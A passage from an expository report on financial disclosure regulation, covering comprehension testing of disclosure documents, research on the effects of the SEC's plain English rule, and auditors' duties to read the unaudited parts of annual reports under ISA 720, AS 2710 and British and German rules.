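A regulator can avoid some of these problems by testing a document on readers, but the result depends heavily on the questions. In 2018 the SEC tested a sample of Form CRS, a document in which brokers and investment advisers explain their services to ordinary investors. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran an online survey through its nationally representative panel and held in-depth interviews in Denver and Pittsburgh. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Releases Investor Testing Report on Form CRS* (2018), the survey asked people what they thought of the form and how well they thought they understood it.

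InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers* reports that nearly 90% of the 1,816 people surveyed said the form would help them make informed decisions, and 75% said it helped them understand key terms and conflicts of interest. But the interviews showed that participants had not absorbed what they read. The Consumer Federation of America wrote to the SEC about this discrepancy. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman, said in the agency's announcement that the results supported its efforts to provide a clear and concise summary.

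The interviews are the better evidence. Readers who misunderstand a document usually don't know it, so asking them whether they understood mainly measures their confidence.

### Comprehension tests for medicine leaflets

European drug regulators use a stricter method. EU law requires the leaflet in a medicine's packet to reflect consultations with its target patients, and companies must submit the results when they apply to sell the medicine. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one way to run a test, although companies may justify another method:

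1. The company defines the key information, such as serious side effects and how to take the medicine. It writes 12 to 15 questions and a set of correct answers.
2. It tries out the questions on three to six people.
3. An interviewer tests the leaflet on participants one at a time, for no more than 45 minutes each. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until it has satisfactory results from a group of ten.
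4. The interviewer tests the final version on ten more people.

Participants should resemble the patients who will take the medicine and include people who find written information difficult. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists cannot take part. The interviewer asks the questions aloud, using different words and a different order from the leaflet, so that participants cannot find the answers just by matching phrases. Participants may consult the leaflet but should answer in their own words where appropriate.

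To pass, a leaflet needs 90% of participants to find the information and 90% of those to show that they understand it. Multiplying the two gives 81%, which the Commission treats as 16 people out of 20. The leaflet must reach that mark on every question, so good results on how to store the tablets cannot make up for a misunderstood warning.

Twenty people is a small sample. If only 70% of all patients could answer a question, a group of 20 would reach 16 correct answers about 24% of the time. A company that keeps testing new groups also has more chances to pass by luck. It has a reason to choose easy questions too, because it runs the test itself or hires someone to do it. The Commission forbids trivial questions and requires companies to submit the questions, the answers, the interviewer's notes and every version tested.

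Many leaflets remain hard to read despite such tests. The Commission found that their language is often too complex and their layout not always user-friendly, especially for elderly people and those with low literacy, according to RAPS, a body for regulatory affairs professionals. The tests probably catch the worst failures on the points their questions cover and do less to improve the rest of the leaflet.

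The same method could work for the chemical company's report. An interviewer might ask shareholders how many cracked tanks the company still uses, and what a leak could do. Many probably couldn't answer from the obscure statement. If they instead read that all the tanks are safe, they would confidently answer "none" to the first question. A tester who took the correct answers from the company's text would mark this right, even though the inspection records show it is wrong. A comprehension test can therefore expose a false or incomplete statement only if someone with access to the evidence writes the answers.

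### The UK Consumer Duty

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives the companies it regulates more discretion. Its Consumer Duty covers what financial firms tell retail customers, including in letters, websites and advertisements. *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty* requires a firm to test communications "where appropriate" before using them and to correct any deficiencies it finds, but sets no pass mark. In deciding whether to test, the firm should consider the importance of the customer's decision, the harm that a misunderstanding could cause, and whether the message is too urgent to wait.

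The results have been uneven. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) draws on a survey of 38 firms and the regulator's other supervisory work. One firm tested all new product communications on customers in vulnerable circumstances and redrafted them until they met its own target of at least 80% correct recall of the key points. This target may be harder to meet than the medicine test's similar pass mark, because participants in that test can look at the leaflet.

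Other firms said they had tested their communications but had little evidence of it, and several treated sales figures or an absence of complaints as proof that customers understood. When the FCA looked at how firms served vulnerable customers, it found that readability testing was common but many firms provided no measures of comprehension. Firms seem to prefer the cheaper readability tests when they can choose the method, so a regulator that wants comprehension tests should probably require them and set the pass mark itself.

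### Choosing a measure

*Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) argues that each readability measure is useful for a particular reader and task, and that one suited to an unaided retail investor may not suit a program extracting data. A regulator also has several tasks of its own.

| Task | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of several thousand filings staff should read | Bog index, or a Fog index adjusted for familiar business words | A high score may reflect a complicated business |
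| Show a company which sentences to fix | Count of breaches of the writing principles | The company may delete a qualification instead of rewriting it |
| Detect growing length | Word count, excluding code and images | Some additions are useful |
| Decide whether the intended readers understand a document | Comprehension test with a pass mark for each question | The result depends on who writes the questions and answers |

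The table omits file size because word count measures the same thing with less distortion from images and code. None of the formulas is a good basis for a penalty, since a company can improve its score by making the document worse.

Comprehension tests take more time, though perhaps less than companies would expect. Twenty 45-minute interviews take 15 hours, a quarter of the 60 hours per filing that the SEC expected its plain English rule to add. Recruiting participants, writing questions and redrafting would take more time. The method works best for short documents, because reading a 50,000-word 10-K at 240 words a minute would take about three and a half hours. For a long report, a regulator could instead test a summary of a few pages, or ask participants to find particular facts in the full text to see whether they are hard to find.

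## What changed after the plain English rule

Researchers have scored thousands of filings from before and after 1998 to find out whether the plain English rule worked. Companies did write more plainly at first, but much of the improvement faded within a few years, and their documents kept growing. There is some evidence that clearer prospectuses helped professional investors. Most of this research does not test whether ordinary investors understood more.

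### An early improvement

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, analysed prospectuses and 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2009 and concluded that the rule had a substantive effect on how managers wrote. The effect extended to 10-Ks, even though in 1998 the SEC only encouraged plain English in those filings. Companies became more likely to improve the style of a 10-K before they issued shares, and those with better corporate governance were also more likely to comply.

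A company about to sell shares has a reason to please investors, and it may want to reuse text from its 10-K in the prospectus. The governance result is less encouraging for a regulator that hopes to rely on advice, because it suggests advice works best on companies that already treat their shareholders well.

In *Regulating Substance Through Form*, McClane (2018) examined 2,255 prospectuses for initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. McClane gave each one a composite score based on the SEC's rule and Handbook. Scores rose steeply from January 1998, when the SEC adopted the rule, although companies did not have to comply until October.

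Readability scores rose in every section McClane examined, including the MD&A and the business description. McClane treats this as a spillover, because the six principles were mandatory only at the front of the prospectus. Some of the improvement may have been compliance, since Rule 421(b) set looser duties for the whole document. The same lawyers also draft most of the sections, and they probably kept the plainer style they had used at the front.

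McClane measured boilerplate separately, by comparing the words in each prospectus with those in prospectuses that other companies in the same industry filed in the previous year. A score of 0 means two texts share no words, and 1 means they use the same words in the same proportions. Any company might write "Our net operating profits last year were", so McClane sorted the repeated sentences by topic and adjusted the measure to leave out such harmless phrases.

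Boilerplate had been increasing before the rule took effect and began to decrease right after. In the risk factors, the decrease started in 1997, which McClane links to the SEC's earlier criticism of generic risks. McClane estimates that average overlap after October 1998 was about 6 percentage points lower in the risk factors but only about 1 point lower in the MD&A, after allowing for the size of the offering, the industry, the banks and the law firms.

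### The fade after 2000

The improvement did not last. Plain English scores peaked in mid-2000 and then drifted down, and boilerplate began to increase again in 2003. The table shows McClane's results for four sections.

| Section of the prospectus | Average overlap with recent prospectuses in the same industry | Plain English score after mid-2000 | Boilerplate after 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 36% | Fell | Rose |
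| MD&A | 33% | Fell well below its level before the rule | Rose |
| Use of proceeds (how the company will spend the money) | 23% | Held up | Rose |
| Business description | 15% | Fell | Did not rise |

McClane does not know why this happened but offers several possible reasons. Companies may have relaxed once the SEC and securities lawyers stopped paying attention, or the SEC may have been unable or unwilling to enforce such a subjective rule. The agency was paying little attention by 2016, when it published a 341-page document asking how to improve disclosure. IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016) counted two sentences in it about the plain English rules, totaling 51 words.

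Cost is a less convincing explanation for the fall in plain English scores. Companies might have ignored the rule to save money, since they risked little more than staff comments and a delay. But McClane found no sign that plainer prospectuses took longer to complete after filing or had higher legal fees. If anything, their fees were slightly lower. Copying did save money, with legal fees $39,600 to $52,000 lower for each additional 10% of overlap with other prospectuses.

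New legal duties probably contributed too. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after several corporate scandals, and companies then had to write about unfamiliar technical subjects. McClane suggests that cautious lawyers copied wording that other law firms and SEC staff had already vetted.

The fade may also partly reflect differences between the companies, since each has only one IPO and McClane had to compare different companies in different years. McClane adjusted for industry and offering size, but the companies that went public in 1999 may have differed from later ones in other ways. Even so, scores fell in three of the four sections, and that is enough reason for a regulator to keep checking compliance for years after a writing rule takes effect.

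### More boilerplate after a warning against it

In 2003 the SEC issued several releases criticising boilerplate in the MD&A. These were guidance rather than rules, but lawyers usually follow such guidance to keep staff comments from delaying an offering.

McClane compared boilerplate in the MD&A with boilerplate in the other sections, before and after the releases. McClane did this for successive IPOs that had the same investment bank, the same law firm acting for the banks, or the same law firm acting for the company. Boilerplate increased more in the MD&A than in the other sections when the IPOs had the same bank or the same banks' law firm. The releases had no measurable effect when the IPOs had the same company law firm.

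McClane's main explanation is that the SEC had signalled it would read the MD&A closely, so drafters chose wording they thought was safe. Suppose the chemical company's lawyers expect the SEC to scrutinise a passage about the cracked tanks. They could describe the tanks in new words, or copy a sentence about equipment failure that SEC staff accepted from a competitor last year. The copied sentence is worse for investors but feels less risky to the lawyers. Some companies may also have had strategic reasons to be vague in a section about to receive more attention.

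Companies were also adapting to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at the time, which complicates this account. McClane answers that the new regulations did not mention boilerplate, but they could still have increased it by making hundreds of companies write about the same new subject. McClane also suggests that new technical requirements may have lowered the MD&A's plain English scores, and those requirements could have increased its boilerplate too. The evidence shows fairly clearly that the guidance failed to reduce boilerplate, but it is weaker on whether the guidance increased it.

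### Longer reports

The SEC had expected plain English to make most prospectuses shorter, as it had in the pilot programme. Instead, the average IPO prospectus in McClane's data grew from just under 40,000 words in 1996 to just over 100,000 in 2010, or about seven hours of reading.

Annual reports grew too. Dyer and colleagues, who found that the median 10-K more than doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, wanted to know which requirements were responsible. They used software that infers topics from words that tend to appear together, and it identified 150 topics. Three of them accounted for virtually all of the growth:

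- fair value and impairment, meaning how a company estimates what its assets are worth and when it must write them down
- internal controls over financial reporting, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to discuss
- risk factors

The amount of text on each topic increased sharply in the year its requirement took effect. Dyer and colleagues also tested whether reports grew because companies had become larger or more complicated, or faced more lawsuits. These factors helped explain why some companies wrote longer reports than others, but not why reports in general kept getting longer.

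Over the same period, the reports became harder to read, less specific and more repetitive. *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft, estimates that the median 10-K in 2013 contained about 3,300 words that repeated another section verbatim, or about 7% of its length.

The plain English requirement evidently did not stop companies from writing long, generic lists of risks. Since 2005, most companies have had to write the risk factors in their 10-Ks in plain English, but Dyer and colleagues found that text about risk factors was relatively hard to read and contained a lot of boilerplate and repetition.

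Still, risk factors were the only one of the three growing topics that appeared to give the market new information, according to the summary of the earlier draft. Shares of companies that wrote more about risks traded more actively, and the text helped predict how strongly their prices would move with the market. Text about internal controls and fair value had no such effect. A regulator that judged these passages only by length or style might therefore have cut the text investors found most useful.

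### What share prices suggest

If clearer writing helps investors, it should affect what they will pay. McClane looked for this effect in the first day of trading after an IPO. Suppose a bank sells a company's shares at $20 and the price reaches $26 by the end of the day. The company has received $6 less per share than investors were willing to pay. Banks set the price about 15% below what they think investors will pay, but the gap is often larger. One theory is that investors demand a bigger discount when they know little about the company, so a large first-day rise, known as underpricing, is a sign of uncertainty.

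Underpricing was greater when a prospectus had more boilerplate in its risk factors, MD&A or use of proceeds, but the plain English score had no statistically significant link with underpricing in any section. McClane also found that banks revised the price upward before the sale more often when the prospectus had more boilerplate. The plain English score again had no clear link with these revisions.

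These results suggest that investors care more about facts specific to the company, like those in the SEC's lawn care example, than about short sentences and the active voice. McClane adds that lawyers may have to find out how likely a risk is and what the company has done about it before they can replace a generic description with a specific one. In the raw data, longer prospectuses also tended to have less underpricing, so investors apparently did not mind length itself.

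McClane estimates that, for an average company, an additional 10% of boilerplate saves up to $52,000 in legal fees, but that the same increase in the risk factors is associated with an extra $5.1 million to $6.1 million in underpricing. Much of this link probably has another cause, such as weaker companies both copying more and having to offer a bigger discount. Otherwise, companies and their well-paid advisers were giving up about $100 for every dollar they saved. McClane tried to rule out such causes by allowing for the company's age, the size of the offering and any venture capital backing, and by looking separately at the most prestigious banks. The results held, but McClane does not claim that they prove causation.

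The evidence on lawsuits is another reason for caution. On average, 4% of the companies faced a class action within a year of their IPO. An additional 10% of boilerplate in the risk factors was associated with a class action probability 2 to 3 percentage points higher, but the same increase in the business description was associated with a probability 2 to 3 points lower. It is hard to see why copied wording would attract lawsuits in one section and prevent them in another.

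### Bond issuers with and without an old prospectus

A familiar weakness of linking readability to financial results is that a complicated business may need complicated text. For example, *Promise & Peril of Plain English*, a study of mutual funds, found that funds' disclosures were harder to read when their risk had increased and easier to read when their past returns were good.

Samuel Bonsall and Brian Miller, two of the researchers who proposed the Bog index, studied 3,659 corporate bonds issued between 1994 and 2014. They describe the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Readability of Financial Disclosures Affect the Bond Market?* They found that companies with less readable annual reports had worse credit ratings and paid more interest. The two main rating agencies, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, also disagreed about these companies more often. A company that improved its report from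 the 75th percentile of difficulty to the median would save about $440,000 a year in interest on an average bond of $430 million, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

A commenter on the post, who claimed to be a rating analyst at Fitch, another agency, objected that complex documents are often a symptom of weak ratings rather than a cause.

The 1998 rule gave Bonsall and Miller a way to test this. Companies with a shelf registration, which let them register securities once and sell them later, could keep using their old prospectus until the registration expired. Companies without one had to write a new prospectus in plain English if they issued bonds just after the rule took effect. The researchers compared how much each group changed. The figures in this table are invented to show the method.

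| | Extra interest over a government bond, before the rule | Extra interest, after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had to write a new prospectus | 2.0 points | 1.6 points | −0.4 |
| Companies that could use an old one | 1.8 points | 1.7 points | −0.1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.3 |

A company that runs nine chemical plants is just as complicated after the rule as before it, so subtracting one period's figure from the other's removes the effect of that complexity. A general fall in interest rates would affect both groups, and subtracting the second row from the first removes that effect too. The remaining change happened only to companies that had to rewrite, at the time when they had to do it, and the complexity of their businesses cannot easily explain it.

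Companies that had to rewrite their prospectuses made them nearly 9% more readable. Their credit ratings improved, the rating agencies disagreed less, and their yields narrowed by nearly 24%, which presumably refers to the extra interest over a government bond rather than the whole yield. A company paying 2 percentage points extra would then save about $2 million a year on a $430 million bond.

Some of that large benefit may have come from better information rather than better wording. The SEC had also barred generic risk factors, so a new prospectus could contain facts that the old one lacked. The comparison cannot separate the two effects, but McClane's results suggest that the facts may have mattered more.

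The companies were also not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with shelf registrations were larger and had more analysts following them. Bonsall and Miller gave some companies more weight to make the groups comparable, and the results held. They also found no similar effect when they repeated the analysis with a made-up, earlier date for the rule. These checks make a coincidence less likely, although another event in late 1998 could still have affected the two groups differently.

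The Fitch commenter also objected that rating agencies use a good deal of confidential information as well as public documents. This makes it surprising that a rewritten prospectus would change a rating, but it does not explain why the change was concentrated among companies that had to rewrite theirs.

The study is the best evidence here that a plain-language mandate can benefit investors and the companies that write for them. But it measures the effect only on professionals and only soon after the rule, when prospectuses were still getting plainer, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasted after they became less plain again.

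### Whether plainer language loses information

Experts sometimes object that jargon is precise and that plain language loses some of the meaning. Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2025) tested this in *Information Flow and Market Efficiency*, using 137,144 quarterly conference calls that 5,084 US companies held with analysts between 2005 and 2019.

On average, about 6% of the words in managers' answers appeared in a finance glossary of more than 8,500 entries. The researchers first had to remove common words such as "my" and "are", which the glossary lists as country codes for Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

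Next they looked at trading after each call. They expected that if investors had understood the news, there would be more trading and a smaller bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that other traders know more than they do. Calls with more jargon were followed by more trading and smaller spreads, but the difference in spreads had disappeared after 30 days. Barth and colleagues conclude that a lack of jargon slows information down, but does not withhold it or make it wrong.

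So even by the paper's account, plainer language did not lose information. The delay was also slight. An increase of one percentage point in jargon was associated with a rise in unusual trading of about 1% of its average level, and this result was only marginally significant for two of the three measures of trading.

It is also unclear whether the jargon caused the difference. Managers may use more jargon when they have a certain kind of news, and the news itself affects trading. To address this, the researchers used the Plain Writing Act of October 2010, a law aimed mainly at government communications. They argue that it influenced companies indirectly, through the companies' dealings with the SEC. After the Act, jargon in managers' answers fell by about 0.2 percentage points, or 3% of its average level. It did not fall in the same way at companies in other countries.

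This part of the study has serious weaknesses. The researchers state that legally binding guidelines arrived only in 2010, but the SEC's plain English rule had bound companies since 1998. Their test also compares calls before and after October 2010, so its estimate of jargon's effect may include the effects of other market changes. It seems to, because the estimated effect on spreads in the first three days is about 100 times larger than in the main analysis, which is implausibly large for a few technical terms.

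The managers' answers did not otherwise become easier to read, as measured by the Fog index, and their answers to financial questions got longer, apparently because they were adding explanations to the technical terms. Those explanations may waste time between experts, since an analyst who hears "free cash flow" already knows which figure the manager means. Replacing the term with "the money we have left over" would be less precise, because that phrase could refer to several figures.

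People reading a prospectus have more time than an analyst on a call, and many do not know the technical terms. The SEC's approach is to keep necessary technical terms and explain them at first use. This suits both kinds of reader, and this study provides no evidence against it.

### Ordinary investors

The SEC wrote the rule mainly for people without professional training, but there is much less evidence about them. McClane cites research finding that companies with more readable 10-Ks had more trades in lots of 100 shares, which are typical of small investors. This may mean that clear writing gives people the confidence to invest, but the SEC's test of Form CRS showed that people can feel confident without understanding what they read.

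IR Magazine describes an experiment that comes closer to the question. Participants judged a company's value after reading its earnings release, and they could also read analysts' comments. When the release was hard to read, participants felt less comfortable evaluating the company, and the analysts' comments influenced them more. Clear writing therefore seems to help people form their own view, which matters if the outside comments are biased or wrong. However, the experiment measured how participants valued the company, not whether they understood the facts.

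None of the studies described here asked ordinary investors factual questions about prospectuses from before and after the rule. A researcher could still do this by giving one group the summary of a 1997 prospectus and another the summary of a similar one from 1999, then asking both what the company's main risks were. Adding a third group with a summary from about 2005 could show whether any gain in understanding had faded along with the plain style.

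## What auditors must do with the unaudited parts of an annual report

The plain English rule made companies write more clearly for a time, but it did not make anyone check whether the text was true. Financial auditors do a little of this checking for annual reports, because they must read the other information (the parts outside the audited accounts). Many countries follow an international standard for this, ISA 720 (Revised), which took effect for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2016.

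The main purpose of these duties is to protect the audit. The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, reasons that a conflict between the narrative and the accounts may mean that one of them is wrong, and that the error could damage the credibility of the accounts and also mislead investors.

Suppose the chair of the chemical company makes three claims in the annual report.

| The chair's claim | What the auditor knows |
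|---|---|
| "Our revenue grew by 12% this year." | The accounts show revenue rising from $500 million to $530 million, which is 6%. |
| "The project to replace our cracked tanks is on schedule." | The auditor has read board minutes that put the project seven months behind. |
| "Our customers trust us more than ever." | Nothing in the audit dealt with customers' trust. |

### Obtaining the documents

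The auditor first asks management which documents make up the annual report and when the company will publish them. The auditor then arranges to get the final versions, if possible before signing the audit report. If a document will not be ready by then, the auditor asks management to confirm in writing that it will hand over the final version before publication.

This standard does not require auditors to read anything outside the annual report or to search the company's website. The annual report usually includes a chair's statement but not a sustainability report that the company publishes separately. The standard also excludes prospectuses, which the SEC's 1998 rule covered.

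### Reading and comparing

The auditor reads all the other information and compares selected items with the financial statements. The auditor uses judgment to select them, and the IAASB suggests considering an item's size, its importance to readers and its sensitivity. Share awards for senior managers are an example of a sensitive item. Junior staff can do the simpler matching. The audit team would almost certainly check the chair's growth figure, because readers care about it and the correct figure can be calculated with a single division.

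The auditor must also consider whether the text conflicts with anything the team learned during the audit. Experienced auditors can often rely on memory, but they may need to check the audit file or ask a colleague. An auditor who knows about the board minutes would see that the chair's claim about the project conflicts with them. Auditors should also remember that managers may be too optimistic about their own plans.

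For any other subject, the auditor only has to stay alert for signs of a misstatement and does not have to gather evidence. The auditor would question the claim about trust if another page of the report showed a fall in customer satisfaction, or if the auditor had learned while auditing sales that two large customers had left. Otherwise, reading the claim would be enough.

The standard defines a misstatement broadly enough to include some bad writing. Information is misstated if it omits or obscures something readers need to understand a matter the company has mentioned. The company's obscure but true sentence about its cracked tanks could therefore count as a misstatement. But the auditor would have to decide that the obscurity was serious enough to influence investors, and the standard has no readability test.

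### Responding to an apparent misstatement

When something looks wrong, the auditor discusses it with management and may ask for supporting evidence. This can lead to three conclusions:

- **The narrative is wrong.** Revenue grew by 6%, and the chair must correct the figure.
- **The accounts are wrong.** The company left $30 million of sales out of them, so revenue did grow by 12%.
- **The auditor's knowledge is out of date.** The contractors have made up the seven months since the board met.

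If the narrative is wrong, the auditor asks management to correct it and checks that the correction is made. If management refuses, the auditor takes the matter to the board or whoever oversees management. If the narrative still isn't corrected, the auditor can describe the misstatement in the audit report or withdraw from the audit where the law allows. In rare cases, the refusal may cast so much doubt on the honesty of the people in charge that the auditor declines to give any opinion on the accounts.

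An auditor who receives the document only after signing has other options, such as issuing an amended report, raising the matter at a shareholders' meeting, or telling a regulator.

The IAASB acknowledges that auditors may find it harder to challenge management's judgments than its facts. Even the claim that the project is "on schedule" could lead to an argument over whether that means the original timetable or a revised one. If the subject is outside the audit, the auditor may not be able to assess management's answer and can ask management to consult a qualified third party. Sometimes the auditor still cannot reach a conclusion.

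### What the auditor tells readers

In a section of the audit report with a heading such as "Other Information", the auditor identifies the documents, states that management is responsible for them, and explains the auditor's own duty to read them. The auditor also says that the audit opinion does not cover them and that "we do not express any form of assurance conclusion thereon". The section ends with a description of any uncorrected misstatement or, far more often, "We have nothing to report in this regard."

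If the chair corrects the first two claims before publication, the auditor has nothing to report, and shareholders do not learn that the chair had to change anything. They also cannot tell that the auditor checked the growth figure against the accounts and the project against board minutes, but had no such source for the claim about trust.

The phrase "nothing to report" also sounds like limited assurance, in which a practitioner reports finding nothing that suggests a material misstatement. But a practitioner giving limited assurance has gathered evidence to support that statement, while ISA 720 does not require auditors to gather evidence beyond what they need to audit the accounts.

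### The American standard

The US equivalent, AS 2710, is narrower. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* currently requires auditors to compare the other information only with the financial statements, not with what else they learned during the audit.

The auditor would respond to the growth claim much as they would under ISA 720. They would ask the company to correct it and, if the company refused, would tell the audit committee and consider adding a paragraph to the audit report, withholding the report or withdrawing from the engagement.

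The project claim is different because it may not conflict with any figure in the accounts. An auditor who noticed the error would have to discuss it with the company. If the company did not correct it, the auditor should inform the company and its audit committee in writing and consider asking a lawyer what to do next. The standard does not require the auditor to tell shareholders.

American auditors do not have to read information on a company's website either, even if the audited accounts appear there. The PCAOB's *AI 20*, a set of official interpretations, says that websites are a means of distribution rather than "documents". It also asks auditors to watch for managers' statements that exaggerate the auditor's work on internal controls over financial reporting.

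AS 2710 does not apply to prospectuses either. Other standards cover the auditor's work on those, including letters to underwriters. So the plain English rule and the auditor's duty to read applied to different documents until the SEC extended the rule to 10-Ks in 2005.

### The PCAOB's attempt to extend the duty

In August 2013, the PCAOB proposed a standard that would have brought American practice closer to the later international one. According to its fact sheet (PCAOB, 2013), auditors would have had to evaluate the other information using the evidence and conclusions from their audit. They would have looked for misstatements of fact as well as conflicts with the accounts, and published the results in the audit report.

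Shareholders would then have learned of an uncorrected claim that the late project was on schedule. But the proposal would not have helped much with the claim about trust. As the law firm Davis Polk (2013) explained, the proposal required no procedures on information that was mainly non-financial, not directly related to the accounts, and not needed by the auditor for the audit.

Ho's *PCAOB Member Brown Wants Renewed Conversation About Auditor’s Role* reports that audit firms objected that the proposal would increase their work and liability, and so make audits more expensive. The PCAOB put the proposal aside and later made the subject a research project. It adopted the other half of its 2013 package, which requires auditors to describe the most difficult matters in an audit. At the same time, the PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017) updated one paragraph of the existing standard but kept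 the sentence saying auditors need not corroborate other information.

Some people still wanted auditors to have a wider duty and were particularly concerned about non-GAAP measures, figures such as "adjusted profit" that companies calculate without following standard accounting rules. In *Q&A*, an interview with a PCAOB board member, Harris reported that both of the agency's advisory groups considered the auditor's role in these measures a high priority.

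The PCAOB nevertheless dropped the project from its agenda in September 2020. J. Robert Brown Jr., another board member, objected in a statement published by the PCAOB, arguing that nobody had meaningfully updated the standard since the 1970s, before companies filed reports electronically or commonly published sustainability reports.

Brown also criticised the removal of two other projects, one on clients that break the law and one on companies that may go out of business. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, as updated in November 2026, lists both on the agenda but not the project on other information. AS 2710 remains in force.

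### Additional duties in Britain

British auditors have to say more than ISA 720 requires. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review*, which examined audits for periods ending in December 2017, describes their duties at that time. Based on their audit work, they had to state whether the strategic report, the directors' report and any separate corporate governance statement were consistent with the accounts, complied with the law, and contained any material misstatements.

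They also had to report any problems they found with certain statements by the directors, including the statement that the annual report as a whole was fair, balanced and understandable. Others covered the company's main risks and its viability, meaning its ability to survive over a period the directors chose, usually three years. The FRC issued a further revision, *ISA (UK) 720* (2026), in May 2026.

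British auditors have a responsibility for clarity as well as truth, although only through the directors' statement that the report is "understandable". An auditor who thinks the report is unreadable has a reason to challenge that statement. But the FRC found a board paper or similar evidence supporting the directors' view in fewer than half of the audits it reviewed.

### Germany's audited management report

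Germany's Commercial Code requires companies above a certain size to have their management report, a narrative part of the annual report, audited along with their accounts. The auditor examines whether the report agrees with the accounts and the audit findings, gives an accurate picture of the company's position, and correctly presents the opportunities and risks of future development.

If the claim about customers' trust were part of that assessment, the auditor would probably want evidence for it, such as a customer survey. But a chair's letter to shareholders is usually outside the management report, so a German auditor would normally only have to read it as other information. A company could therefore move a doubtful claim from the audited text into the letter, where the auditor would do less work on it.

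The table compares what happens under each set of rules if the company refuses to correct the false claims.

| Rules | 12% growth | Project "on schedule" | Customers' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 720 | The auditor describes the error in the audit report or withdraws. | The auditor describes the error in the audit report or withdraws. | The auditor does nothing unless something looks wrong. |
| AS 2710 | The auditor tells the audit committee and considers telling shareholders. | An auditor who notices writes to the company and its audit committee. | The auditor does nothing unless something looks wrong. |
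| PCAOB proposal of 2013 | The auditor describes the error in the audit report. | The auditor describes the error in the audit report. | The auditor would probably have done no specific work on it. |
| German audit, if the claims are in the management report | The auditor takes the error into account in the audit opinion. | The auditor takes the error into account in the audit opinion. | The auditor probably asks for evidence. |

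### How often auditors report a misstatement

Auditors almost never report a problem with other information. Fu and Simnett (2024), in *Understanding and evaluating the effectiveness of ASA 720*, examined the audit reports of listed companies in Australia, which has its own version of the international standard. Only three (0.03%) of the 8,940 reports issued between 2017 and 2022 contained an audit opinion modified because of other information or for a related reason.

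The low figure may mean that the duty works well, because a company has a strong reason to fix an error before its auditor tells shareholders about it, and researchers cannot see those corrections in the published report. But the figure would be just as low if auditors missed most errors.

In 85% of the reports, auditors said they had received all the other information by the time they signed. In 14.3% they had received only part of it, and in 0.7% none. Large companies were less likely to have provided everything. The share of auditors who had received everything rose from 79% in 2017 to 88.4% in 2022, and Fu and Simnett suggest that having to disclose what they had received may have helped auditors get the documents in time.

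The FRC's review is more useful as evidence of what auditors do with the documents, because its inspectors looked at the audit files. They examined 30 audits by six large firms and found that the work varied considerably, even within the same firm. Some teams had carefully linked statements in the annual report to what they had learned in the audit, while others had left little or no evidence of any work.

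| What the FRC looked for | Audits where it found this, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sufficient work on the company's key performance indicators | 20 |
| Work on whether the list of main risks was complete | 10 |
| A challenge to the period that directors chose for assessing viability | 7 |
| Targeted work on whether the report was fair, balanced and understandable | 4 |

Auditors concentrated on financial information and did less work on subjects such as strategy. The FRC noted that a lack of audit work does not make the text inaccurate, but does make errors more likely to go undetected. Its acting head of audit, Mike Suffield, said in the FRC's *Auditors must improve their work on the ‘front end’ of company reports* (2018) that auditors had to do more of this work and do it better.

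The FRC linked the variation to the lack of detailed instructions in the auditing standards and in the firms' own procedures. The IAASB's *Proposed ISA 720* (2014) reported that some respondents to the board's first draft had expected the proposals to be unworkable or to lead auditors to do different things. The board revised the draft and consulted again, but the final standard still left much to the auditor's judgment.

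The British evidence makes it harder to treat the Australian figure as proof that annual reports are accurate. But the British evidence comes from a small sample in another country, soon after the new standard was introduced, and practice may have improved since.

### What readers think the auditor has done

The FRC says that many users of annual reports wrongly assume the whole document has been audited. Ho writes that investors often believe auditors have checked non-GAAP measures and sustainability reports. Neither gives a figure, so it is unclear how common the mistake is. In 2024, Fu and Simnett were still calling for research into how readers interpret the auditor's wording.

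The mistake is plausible because the audit report appears in the same document as the chair's statement, and a reader has to find the disclaimer to learn that the opinion does not cover the statement. The disclaimer is often vague. The IAASB's technical director said in FM magazine's *Revised IAASB standard increases auditors’ involvement with “other information”* that readers should understand which documents the auditor had considered. In Australia, only 21.7% of audit reports named them. A common alternative was to define the other information as everything in the annual report except the financial report and the auditor's report.

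### Should auditors do more?

The first argument for a narrow duty is cost. Auditors already know the accounts and have read the board minutes, so comparing the narrative with both takes little extra work. To check the claim about customers' trust, they would have to commission a survey or assess someone else's, and the shareholders would ultimately pay for that work.

A wider duty could also expose auditors to more lawsuits over statements they are not trained to judge. EY (2018), one of the largest audit firms, opposed widening the duty in a separate American standard for companies outside the PCAOB's system. It objected to adding the concept of a "misstatement of the other information", which was already in the international standard.

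Forecasts are also a problem because nobody can verify them in advance. An auditor worried about liability might press the chair to delete a useful forecast or make it vague, much as drafters may have turned to boilerplate after the SEC's 2003 releases.

These arguments are good reasons not to audit every sentence, but they are weaker reasons for the limits in AS 2710. If an American auditor already knows that the project is late, telling shareholders about an uncorrected error would take little extra work, although it could lead to a dispute with the company or a lawsuit. An auditor can also partly check forecasts by testing their assumptions.

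A wider duty would not guarantee better work. British auditors must audit parts of the directors' pay report, yet the FRC found that in ten of the 30 audits they had not done enough to verify the pay figures. A regulator that extended the duty would need to specify the work auditors must do and inspect it.

A cheaper improvement would be to make auditors publish a short list of what they compared. For the chair's statement, the auditor could report having checked the growth figure against the accounts and the project's progress against board minutes, and having done no work on the claim about customers' trust. The most careful teams in the FRC's review already kept such records in their files.

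## How a sustainability report is assured

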